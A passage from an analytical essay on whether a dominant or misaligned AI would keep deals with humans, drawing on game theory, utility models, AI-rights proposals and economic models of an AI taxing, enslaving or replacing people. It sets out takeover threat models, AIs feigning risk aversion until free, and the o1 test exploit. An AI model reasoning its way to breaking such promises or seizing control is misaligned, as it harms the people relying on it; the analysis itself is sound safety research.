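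*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake that Alice and Bob have not yet seen. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, even though neither cares about the colour itself. No robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

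Once they see that the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and knows he was wrong. Alice won't agree to any change, because she has the whole cake. The contract is therefore renegotiation-proof, but Bob would gain by breaking it. Critch and Russell acknowledge this when they suggest that making such bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, as long as the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

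If only one party can break the contract, the bet becomes a bad one for the other. Suppose Bob will be strong enough to ignore the contract. He will take the whole cake if it is green but insist on half if it is red. Alice then expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 she would get if they always cut the cake in half. A dominant AI would be in Bob's position, since it could collect on the bets it won and cancel the ones it lost.

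An AI might also win most of the bets. Suppose it gives each of a series of events a 60% chance, humans give each a 50% chance, and 60 out of every 100 happen. If the two sides start with equal weights, the AI will have 88% of the weight after 100 events and 98% after 200. With logarithmic utility, its share of whatever they are still dividing would equal its share of the weight. So a contract that both sides thought fair could transfer nearly everything to the better forecaster without either side breaking it.

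Humans could keep the weights fixed by adopting the AI's forecasts, since the weights don't change if both sides have the same beliefs. But humans might have good reason not to trust forecasts from an AI that wants something from them. Critch's theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has decided not to change its own beliefs.

The theorem also assumes that the machine will follow the policy. In Critch's setting, the machine is a separate agent that the parties build, and neither party interferes later. A dominant AI would be both the machine and one of the parties. Pareto optimality also doesn't protect the weaker side. Critch points out that a policy that serves only one party is Pareto-optimal too, and that the theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without an agreement.

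### Agreements that leave nobody worse off than the default

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced a stricter standard in 2022, the safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the parties deal with each other so that every party ends up at least as well off as by default, however the default would have turned out, so the parties don't have to agree on what would have happened.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war. Both would avoid the losses of fighting.

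*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a more detailed example based on the game of Chicken. In Chicken, each player does best by daring while the other swerves, and both do very badly if both dare. In the paper's version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more.

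Before playing, the two agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that they will then act according to a plan that depends on what they wrote. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for instance, the second concedes and the first pays it 3 out of the 8. Their payoffs change as follows (the first player's comes first):

| What the players choose | Original game | With the agreement |
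|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players will make the same choices as before. Whatever they choose, neither player does worse than in the original game, and at least one does better.

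Even so, the players might not keep the agreement. If the first player dares and the second swerves, the first gets 8 and then owes the second 3. Paying would leave the first with 5, the same as it would have had by default. If it refuses to pay, it keeps all 8 and leaves the second with 0, which is less than the second would have had without an agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rule this out by assuming that the players can make binding commitments.

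DiGiovanni and colleagues build the commitment into software. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A renegotiation program has a default strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. It works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
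3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same improvement, each plays its part in the improvement. If not, both follow their defaults.

For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting for their employers. A meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, a meeting in slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a meeting in slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Renegotiation programs could turn every such clash into a meeting in slot 3. The programs would still bargain just as hard, since they turn to slot 3 only after their default choices have clashed.

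An insurance contract is attractive to both sides before the outcome is known, but one side loses afterward. Renegotiation programs benefit both players afterward by definition, so DiGiovanni and colleagues have to show that players would want to use them beforehand. A player might worry that being willing to renegotiate would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player prefers some renegotiation program if it is certain that the other won't punish it for this willingness, and if it chooses to renegotiate whenever its expected payoff is the same either way.

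They also argue that, under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. This claim is less secure, because a player who knows that its rival will accept this minimum may have a reason to offer less. The minimum may also be worth little. If two parties are dividing a fixed stock of resources, one Pareto-optimal outcome for each party gives everything to the other, so the minimum is zero and protects each party only from outcomes worse than getting nothing, such as mutual destruction.

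### Why a peaceful takeover leaves nothing to save

Safe Pareto improvements make everyone better off by saving something that the default would waste. Suppose an AI could seize all resources by force, but the fighting would destroy 6% of them. By default, the AI would get 94% and humans would get nothing. If humans handed over control peacefully, the two sides could divide the 6% that fighting would have destroyed. The AI would need at least 94% to be no worse off than if it had fought, so humans could get at most 6%.

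As the AI becomes stronger, a fight destroys less and the most that humans can get falls. If the AI can take over without fighting, it gets 100% by default, and humans can get something only if the AI gets less. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the general point that if an outcome of the original game is already Pareto-optimal, a safe Pareto improvement must leave it unchanged, because raising one player's payoff would lower another's.

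An extension of the method lets the players sell an outside party a contract that pays out according to how the game ends. With this addition, a safe Pareto improvement exists in almost any game that is not constant-sum. A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Dividing the future is a constant-sum game if an AI can win without fighting and both sides value each unit of resources equally.

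Humans might not even receive the 6% in the earlier case. The AI offered it to avoid a fight, but after a peaceful handover it no longer faces one. It can then keep the deal and get 94%, or break it and get 100%.

### Paying an AI enough that it has no regrets

A proposed "no regret" rule for paying AIs uses a similar baseline. It covers an AI that helps humans without first negotiating payment, perhaps by revealing that it is misaligned. If the AI acted because it reasonably believed it was helping, its developer would try to repay it enough that it did not regret helping, plus a good margin.

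Suppose an AI values resources linearly and has a 5% chance of taking over, which it gives up by revealing itself. To accept a deal, it must expect to receive more than 5% of future resources in return. If it believes humans are only 50% likely to keep their promise, they have to promise it more than 10%. The rule has to judge regret by what the AI knew when it helped. If the AI later learned that its takeover would have succeeded, it would regret helping unless it received everything.

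The rule also rewards ruthlessness. An AI that would have destroyed humanity without hesitation gives up more by cooperating than one that was reluctant to hurt anyone, so the rule entitles it to more compensation. This could give AIs a reason to make their own goals more aggressive.

While humans are still in control, a payment that beats the no-deal baseline can be enough for an AI to keep a deal, because the AI cannot take more. The AI in the running example has no reason to regret its deal either, but once it is dominant, its share also has to match the breaking baseline, which would require humans to give up the whole 10% they were promised.

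The AI could make a "no regret" promise of its own, to give humans enough that they would not regret freeing it. Humans who put their prospects at 1% without a deal would need only a little more than 1%, instead of 10%. The AI would still gain by breaking the promise, but only about 1 percentage point, so a much smaller loss of trade, or a much weaker dislike of breaking its word, would be enough to stop it.

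## Terms that cost a dominant AI very little

If an AI has linear returns to resources, the only way to lower c, the cost of performing in the keeping condition, is for it to promise less. Other AIs might value their last unit of resources far less than their first, so giving up even a large share could matter little to them.

### What the promised share costs

Stating an AI's loss from a term as a percentage of its attainable value makes it easier to compare different AIs. Attainable value is how much more the AI values having all resources than having almost none.

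An AI with linear returns, such as one that can always turn more resources into the paperclips it wants, loses 1% of its attainable value if it gives up 1% of all resources.

Suppose instead that the AI has logarithmic returns, on a scale that runs from 0 for one millionth of all resources to 1 for all of them. Six tenfold steps separate a millionth from the whole, so each step is worth a sixth of the scale. An AI that gives up a fraction f then loses

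−log₁₀(1 − f) / 6.

This AI would lose about 0.07% of its attainable value by giving up 1% of its resources. It would lose about 5% by giving up half, because halving its resources takes it down less than a third of one of the scale's six tenfold steps. These figures depend on where the scale starts. If the universe could support 10⁵⁴ human lives, and the scale started at the resources for a single life, there would be 54 steps, and the AI would lose only about 0.6% by giving up half.

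An AI might want only to keep its original data centre running undisturbed and recording high rewards forever. If that takes a millionth of all resources, the AI could give away the rest without losing anything it values.

An AI might also be satisfied only by a much larger share of resources, such as enough to outweigh any possible coalition against it. If the value it gets rises in proportion to its share up to 60% and then stays flat, it can give humans 40% without losing anything, but if it gave them half, it would lose a sixth of its attainable value. Finally, an AI could have mixed values, with half its attainable value coming from a goal that a millionth of resources satisfies and half from a goal whose value rises in proportion to its share.

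| The AI's values | Cost of giving up 1% | Cost of giving up 10% | Cost of giving up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear returns | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Logarithmic returns (six steps) | 0.07% | 0.8% | 5% |
| A millionth is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% is enough | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Half linear, half easily satisfied | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

When keeping a promise means giving up little, a weak motive can be enough for the AI to keep it. Suppose an AI's only reason to keep its word is that it dislikes breaking it, and this dislike is worth 1% of the value it could attain. If its returns to resources are linear, it will keep a promise to give away as much as 1% of its resources. If they are logarithmic, it will give away as much as 13%. If the dislike is worth 5%, the limits rise to 5% with linear returns and about 50% with logarithmic returns.

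Humans can also ask for less if they too have diminishing returns to resources. On the same six-step scale, 10% of all resources would give humans 83% of their attainable value, and 1% would give them 67%. If they accepted 1% instead of 10%, they would lose about 17 percentage points of value, but an AI with linear returns would give up only 1 point instead of 10.

### Risk as a cost

The table leaves out the danger of letting humans have resources. Humans with a tenth of everything could build their own AIs and might eventually challenge the dominant one. Suppose keeping the promise creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI loses everything. An AI that needs only a millionth of all resources loses nothing by handing over a tenth, but the risk lowers its expected value by 0.1%. If it had no other reason to keep its promise, the AI would break it.

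An AI that wants little may still insist on control. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Alex Mallen recommends giving AIs the things they turn out to want that are easy to provide, such as positive reinforcement of their behaviour. But he warns that AIs with such preferences are still at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI that expects to meet a powerful rival later would also have a use for extra resources, even if its final aims are modest.

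A dominant AI would give up the least under terms that leave humans comfortable and harmless. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes one version, in which a misaligned AI gives humans a small utopia and uses most of the universe for its own ends. The solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources within reach, and Forethought thinks the AI could probably prevent humans from competing with it through surveillance that would take few resources and wouldn't interfere much with their happiness. The AI would find it much harder to agree to give humans 10% of the universe to use as they like, even if it had no use for that 10%.

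### Why a low cost is not a reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI has no reason to give something up just because it would lose little by doing so. He was answering supporters of rapid AI development who claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

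Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in a shell to capture its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a hole that let sunlight through to Earth would lose the AI about one part in 2.2 billion of the light. The billionaire Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, would lose the same proportion of his wealth by giving someone $77. He could give $77 to someone who would like it, but he doesn't do this for everyone who would. In Yudkowsky's view, whether he gives the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is.

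The keeping condition leads to the same conclusion. If the AI has no reason to keep its promise, it will break it even when c is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that needs only a millionth of all resources is a borderline case. If keeping the promise also carries no risk, c is exactly zero and the AI is indifferent, so a trivial inconvenience could determine whether it keeps the promise.

Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and far more than three billion things cost $77. Earth is likewise one of countless things for which a superintelligence could use a tiny part of its resources. A promise singles out one of these things, but that affects only an AI that gives some weight to having promised.

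Yudkowsky also doubts that developers would stop at AIs with modest wants. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he expects training on hard problems to produce persistence. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the software, which gave it the answer.

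The o1 example is stronger evidence about persistence than about values. An AI can pursue a task relentlessly and still gain nothing from a second galaxy. The commercial argument is harder to dismiss, because a world with many AIs that have modest goals could still contain one with ambitious goals. Ambitious AIs also have more reason to seek dominance, so an AI that became dominant by its own efforts would be more likely than average to give up a lot that it values by sharing. This selection effect would be weaker if humans freed the AI as part of a deal.

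### Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

Some AI safety researchers accept that an AI with no concern for humans would not spare them, but think that a very slight concern would be enough. People often protect weaker creatures when they have to give up little to do so, and AIs trained on human writing might pick up a trace of this attitude. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that keeping humans alive would require an extremely small sacrifice from the AI, mainly a delay to its industrial expansion of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

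Suppose a billionth of all resources would give every human a decent life, and the value the AI gets from everything else is proportional to the resources it uses. Then the AI gives up about a billionth of its attainable value by sparing humans. If it values humans having decent lives at a millionth of its attainable value, it gains about a thousand times what it gives up.

This calculation assumes that the AI wants humans to have enough. It might instead want as much human happiness as possible, but value a unit of resources spent on humans at only a millionth of the same unit spent on its own projects. It would then spend every unit on its own projects, and humans would get nothing. A slight concern for humans leads the AI to give them a small share of resources only if that concern has diminishing returns.

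The AI might also be interested in humans in ways they don't want. Redwood Research points out that AIs could develop preferences about people because people featured heavily in their training. Some of those preferences might lead an AI to kill people, or to change them so drastically, without their informed consent, that it amounted to killing them. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor but doesn't dismiss it.

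MIRI answers that the size of the solar system hardly matters once an AI cares about humans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would sustain everyone alive. On this view, sparing humans would take few resources, but the AI would still have to be made to care about them. People who count on an AI being slightly kind could agree, since they claim only that the amount of care required is tiny and might arise without anyone managing to instil it on purpose.

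Even if they are right, slight kindness would give an AI little reason to keep a large promise. The AI that gives decent human lives a millionth of the weight in its values would use the billionth of its resources needed to provide them whether or not it had promised anything. If it had promised 10%, it could break the promise and still leave humans enough to live on. It would need some further motive, such as a dislike of breaking its word, to hand over the rest.

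### Training AIs to want less

Developers might be able to influence how an AI values resources. Forethought suggested in 2024 that if humans were going to lose control to a misaligned AI, they should prefer one with diminishing returns to resources, and one with some desire for humans to do well by their own standards. It argued that these simple traits might be easier to instil than complex human values.

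Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) made a more specific proposal. It recommends training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion, under which the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

The number α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility cannot exceed 1, and with α at 0.01 per dollar, an AI with $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995. If it later owned everything, it could give away all but $1,000 and lose about 0.005% of the utility it could attain. With α at one millionth per dollar, it could keep $10 million, give away the rest, and lose the same percentage.

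While a rebellion might still fail, the same formula gives the price of an AI's cooperation. Suppose an AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks humans are 51% likely to pay what they promise. If α is 0.01, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, since

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × 394)) > 0.50.

No payment can persuade a risk-averse AI not to take over if it thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive. Forethought accepts that its method may fail with extremely powerful AIs for this reason. Once an AI is that confident, its risk aversion helps humans only by making promise-keeping a small sacrifice.

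Making an AI as risk-averse as possible would also backfire. An extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with a lower level of risk aversion (α = 0.01) would cooperate.

Forethought wants AIs to be risk-averse about real resources, such as money and computing power, rather than about points that humans award. An AI could be risk-averse about points but still want as many paperclips as possible, and points would not restrain it once it could take over. For the same reason, Forethought suggests letting AIs choose between gambles for real resources during training and, subject to safety checks, spend what they win. Developers could check an AI's choices with the formula, which is easier than judging how well it had followed complicated instructions.

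The main doubt is whether the training would carry over to much larger stakes. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but acknowledges that a real chance at world domination is vastly different from those gambles. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also imitate risk aversion until it was free to act. Forethought argues that an AI would have little reason to abandon these preferences after reflection, because nobody could exploit them through a series of bets. MIRI is more sceptical about easygoing AIs in general, because an AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that was not content with it.

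### What the experiments found

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) describes an early test in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then tested it at astronomically high ones. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They used two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote short first-person descriptions, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave them to one copy of a model as instructions. They then trained a second copy, without those instructions, to respond more like the first in open-ended situations involving uncertainty.

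The test questions looked quite different from the training material. In one of them, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the whole $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing the whole $70,000

The first gamble gains $14,280 on average and the second gains $678,800, so an AI with linear returns would take the second. An AI with α at 0.01 would take the first, because it cares almost entirely about avoiding ruin.

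The trained Gemma models did nearly as well on such questions as models that could read the description while answering. The Qwen models improved much less on average. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the original form of question. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better.

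Character training also had side effects. It made all four models favor immediate rewards more, and it made the largest Gemma model too cautious about gambles near the point of indifference. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for humans to use them to secure cooperation.

These results are more relevant to deals with an AI that could still lose than to a dominant AI's promise, because models in the main tests choose between gambles. A dominant AI that owes humans 10% faces no gamble. Its choice depends on whether it values the last 10% so little that a weak motive for keeping its word can outweigh the loss.

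A model could pass the tests without meeting this requirement. It might have learned to avoid risky options while still valuing every extra unit of resources, and once it was dominant, keeping everything might not be risky. A more direct test would require a model to give up a certain amount of resources if it wants to keep a promise, and measure whether it is willing to give up more as it becomes richer.

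## Terms under which the AI keeps gaining from humans

An AI might keep even a promise that requires it to give up a lot if it would lose more by breaking it. In the keeping condition, this loss is b, the AI's future gains from humans. For b alone to support the promised 10% in the running example, it would have to be worth 10 points.

As before, trade counts towards b only if humans would really stop dealing with an AI that broke its word.

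### The case for letting AIs own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade could keep the peace between humans and misaligned AIs. They propose that the law let AIs own property, make enforceable contracts and sue anyone who damages them. Their proposal is meant for AIs roughly as powerful as humans, which could do humanity great harm but would run a serious risk by trying.

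Under present law, an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each side can either attack the other, meaning disempower it for good, or ignore it. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows (the AI's first):

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so each side attacks although both would prefer peace.

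One remedy would be to give AIs a basic right to welfare, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still use the AI for their own ends, but they would have to treat it less badly. In the example, if the AI obeys, it then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers obeying to a mutual attack, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it, which would give them 3,000.

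Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile. The 5,000 that humans could have had by attacking an unresisting AI must now be split so that the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000. If that payoff were 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no split would satisfy both sides. The right also lacks credibility. Every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves humans worse off, so an AI has reason to expect that they will withdraw the right when it becomes inconvenient.

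The same objection applies to much of what humans would want from a dominant AI. If the AI leaves humans the solar system, or a tenth of everything, it transfers value to them without creating any. Humans would then be the ones relying on a right that the stronger side gives up resources to honor.

Trade is different because it creates value. Suppose a buyer pays 3 for something worth 1 to the seller and 6 to him. Both gain, but whoever has to perform second could cheat, so they need a court to enforce the deal. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because a successful attack might leave no court and nobody to bring a suit. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on large numbers of ordinary deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Each side refrains from attacking because it wants the deals to continue. If each deal is worth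 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

### Why past trade does not deter an attack

This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if the AI has a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.999, that is 3,000, so no number of deals would be enough. δ has to be above 0.9994, which is less demanding if deals are frequent. With one deal a day, it corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.80 a year.

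A more serious problem is that in their model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks. An AI that attacks after 2,000 deals therefore loses the 6,000 it has earned. In reality, it could probably keep most of its earnings. It would then have them whether or not it attacked, like the 85 points in the running example, so only the value of future trade could deter it.

In a three-round version of the model, each round of trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. An AI that attacks loses its earnings from trade, so it does better to trade in all three rounds and finish with 12. If it could keep those earnings, it would trade twice, attack in the last round, and finish with 18.

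Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. Much of their argument holds if trade is frequent and has no foreseeable end. But trade also makes humans richer, which gives an attacker more to seize.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But all these people stood to lose from violence, so the evidence only weakly supports relying on trade to restrain an AI that could take what it wanted without risk.

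Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI that is powerful enough. Below that level, an AI has two reasons not to attack humans: it might suffer in the fighting, and it would lose the trade. Only the loss of trade would deter a dominant AI. Trade might also help an AI become dominant by giving it money for computing power, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AIs would attack without trade, and that the law could forbid AIs that own property from building up their power. Humans could enforce this rule only until an AI became dominant.

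### Rival AIs that humans can move between

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, studies AIs that humans cannot punish. In this model, mentioned earlier, humans lose their protections one at a time. The AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans produce it.

Once human sanctions no longer work, Thompson supposes that there are several equally strong AIs, each supreme in its own territory. If the local AI steals everything, humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI can instead skim, which means taking less and leaving humans enough to make them stay. Let

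- S be what it gets in the period when it steals everything,
- T be what it gets in each period if it skims, and
- s be what it gets in each period after a theft, once humans have left.

If the AI skims for ever, its total payoff is T/(1 − δ). If it steals, it gets S now and s in every later period, for a total of S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

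δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

In the keeping condition, c is S − T, what the AI gives up today by not stealing, and b is δ(T − s)/(1 − δ), the future gains it would lose by stealing. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI's discount factor δ must be at least 0.5 for the condition to hold. At exactly 0.5, b and c are both 4.

| What the AI takes each period (T) | Lowest discount factor at which it refrains from theft |
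|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1 (never reached) |

The better the terms are for humans, the more patient the AI has to be to keep the agreement. An AI that takes only 3 each period loses little when humans leave, so it is more tempted to steal everything. Thompson expects AIs to compete for human producers by taking less from them, which would increase that temptation.

The rivals in this model only give humans somewhere else to go, without enforcing anything. Humans lose that option if the AIs collude or one outgrows the rest.

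### Whether humans would really stay away

Thompson assumes that humans leave for good if the local AI steals. He defends this threat by showing that they would rather leave than stay and suffer the same theft every period. But they could also return to the old arrangement, in which the local AI skims. By Thompson's own ranking, humans lose less under that arrangement than under a rival. The local AI also gains if they return, because it gets 6 each period instead of 2. The threat is therefore not even weakly renegotiation-proof, because both sides would prefer to call off the punishment. An AI that expects humans to call it off can steal 10 and then go back to getting 6 each period.

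A version of the penance described earlier can repair the threat. After a theft, humans leave, and they return only in the period after the AI has paid them reparations. Suppose the AI still collects 2 in the period when it pays, but has to hand over 4, so its payoff for that period is −2. With a discount factor of 0.5, its choices compare as follows:

- If it never steals, its total payoff is 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12.
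- If it steals once and then pays, it gets 10 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 12 = 12.
- When the reparations fall due, paying is worth −2 + 0.5 × 12 = 4.
- Refusing to pay, then and ever after, is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4.

The AI is therefore barely willing to refrain from theft, and barely willing to pay reparations if it does steal. If the reparations were any smaller, it would steal, and if they were any larger, it would refuse to pay. A more patient AI leaves more room for error in setting them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI's payoff in the reparations period could be anything from −34 to about 1.6.

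Humans also have to prefer insisting on the reparations to returning early. Suppose they lose 6 in each period of skimming and 7 in each period under the rival. In the reparations period they lose 7 but receive 4, for a net loss of 3, which is better than the 6 they would lose by returning early. They would insist on any reparations above 1, the extra loss from staying away for one more period.

Reparations of the right size deter theft at the same minimum discount factor as the threat of permanent flight, so the possibility of renegotiation doesn't have to weaken deterrence here. But reparations work only if humans hold out together, and at best they restore skimming.

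### A single AI that taxes

In Thompson's next case, humans cannot leave. He draws on models of predatory government by the economist Mancur Olson, one of them developed with Martin McGuire. A ruler who controls a whole society has an "encompassing interest" in its output, since the ruler can take more from people who produce more. If the AI takes everything from humans, they have little reason to keep producing, so the AI may gain more by taxing them.

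The condition is the same as before, except that s is now what the AI can collect from people who have stopped trying. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient enough to meet it because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that it would behave like a rational autocrat.

But this AI never trades. Thompson ranks paying for zinc as worse for the AI than anything else it could do, including living on the little that remains after a theft. Humans have no choices in this version of the model. If they survive, it is because taxing them is more profitable than stealing everything, not because of anything the AI promised.

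For example, suppose humans would produce 20 units per period if untaxed, and 20(1 − t) at a tax rate of t. The AI collects 20t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50%, when humans produce 10 units and keep 5. If the AI had promised to tax them at 10%, it would collect 1.8 units by keeping its promise and 5 by breaking it. Wanting humans to keep producing gives the AI a reason to choose 50% over 100%, but no reason to choose 10%.

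Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient AI that owned humans would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them. An AI could therefore satisfy the patience condition while breaking almost any agreement humans would have wanted.

Thompson also suggests that an AI might choose to limit itself. It could fix its tax rates in advance, cap its share or promise due process, because people produce more when they expect to keep more of what they make. An old agreement could help if it already contained a suitable cap. But greater output also gives the AI more to steal. Suppose a cap raises the AI's steady income from 6 to 7 and raises what it could seize at once from 10 to 14. The lowest discount factor at which it refrains from theft then rises from 0.5 to about 0.58.

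Patience also stops protecting humans if the AI can foresee that they will become useless. Over two periods, the AI gets T + δS if it waits one period before stealing and S + δs if it steals now. Waiting is better under the same condition as before. An AI that knows it will not need humans after the tenth period would therefore tax them for nine periods and take everything in the tenth, unless they foresaw this and stopped producing first.

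A patient AI also has more reason to replace humans. Suppose it could use 40 units once to build machines that give it 10 units in every later period, instead of the 6 it gets from taxing humans. The extra 4 units per period are worth 4δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 40 if the discount factor δ is above about 0.91. An AI with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.91 would tax humans, and a more patient one would replace them.

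### An AI that pays in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one opportunity to take anything from humans, so it has no future tax income to protect. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Humans first choose how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is so little to steal that the AI would rather ignore them. But the AI could get more by paying them in advance to produce zinc for it.

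Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it buys from humans, minus the price, and let I be what the AI gets by ignoring humans. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies E by a discount factor β. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E. If E = 5 and I = 4, for example, β must be at least 0.8. Humans deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

This is the only case in which Thompson's AI compensates humans for anything once it is too strong to punish. In the hard case, humans free the AI first and wait for their reward. Here the AI does its part first and humans owe it work they haven't done yet, so they don't have to trust a promise from the AI.

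Trading on credit is the best outcome for humans in this model, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest case. Humans do better because they can refuse to produce, which they could not do when the AI taxed them. If they could refuse together under taxation, they might get paid then too. And if the AI could force them to work in the credit case, it wouldn't need to pay them. Thompson lets the AI steal from humans, trade with them or ignore them, but not coerce them.

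The payment also has to be something the AI can't take back. The model ends when humans deliver the zinc, but a real AI could then seize whatever it had paid. It could take back land, but not food that people had eaten or a vaccine they had received. Payment in advance therefore works better for wages than for a lasting share of the universe.

### Whether humans would still have anything to sell

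In all these cases, humans must be able to produce something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Salib and Goldstein give two reasons this might remain true for a long time.

An AI could keep gaining from humans if they stay better than AIs at some tasks. Robots might remain clumsy at delicate work, for instance, and AIs trained on human writing might prefer humans to do certain things. But Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to disappear eventually.

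They place more weight on comparative advantage, which the economist Noah Smith has also used to argue that humans will still have well-paid work. Suppose Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because the half hour would cost her $500 in lost earnings. A superhuman AI might hire humans for the same reason. For example, if it wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, it might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to search for primes.

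AIs can copy themselves, so they probably won't be short of time the way Alice is. Salib and Goldstein expect them to be short of something else, perhaps chips or energy. They argue that an arbitrarily intelligent AI could still gain from trading with humans if human workers don't use much of the AI's scarcest resource and the AI always has a valuable use for more of it.

Humans don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Suppose a maintenance job takes an AI one chip-hour and 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. A human can do it without chips, but it takes 20 kWh to keep the human alive and housed in the meantime. If a kilowatt-hour is worth $1, the costs depend on how scarce chips are:

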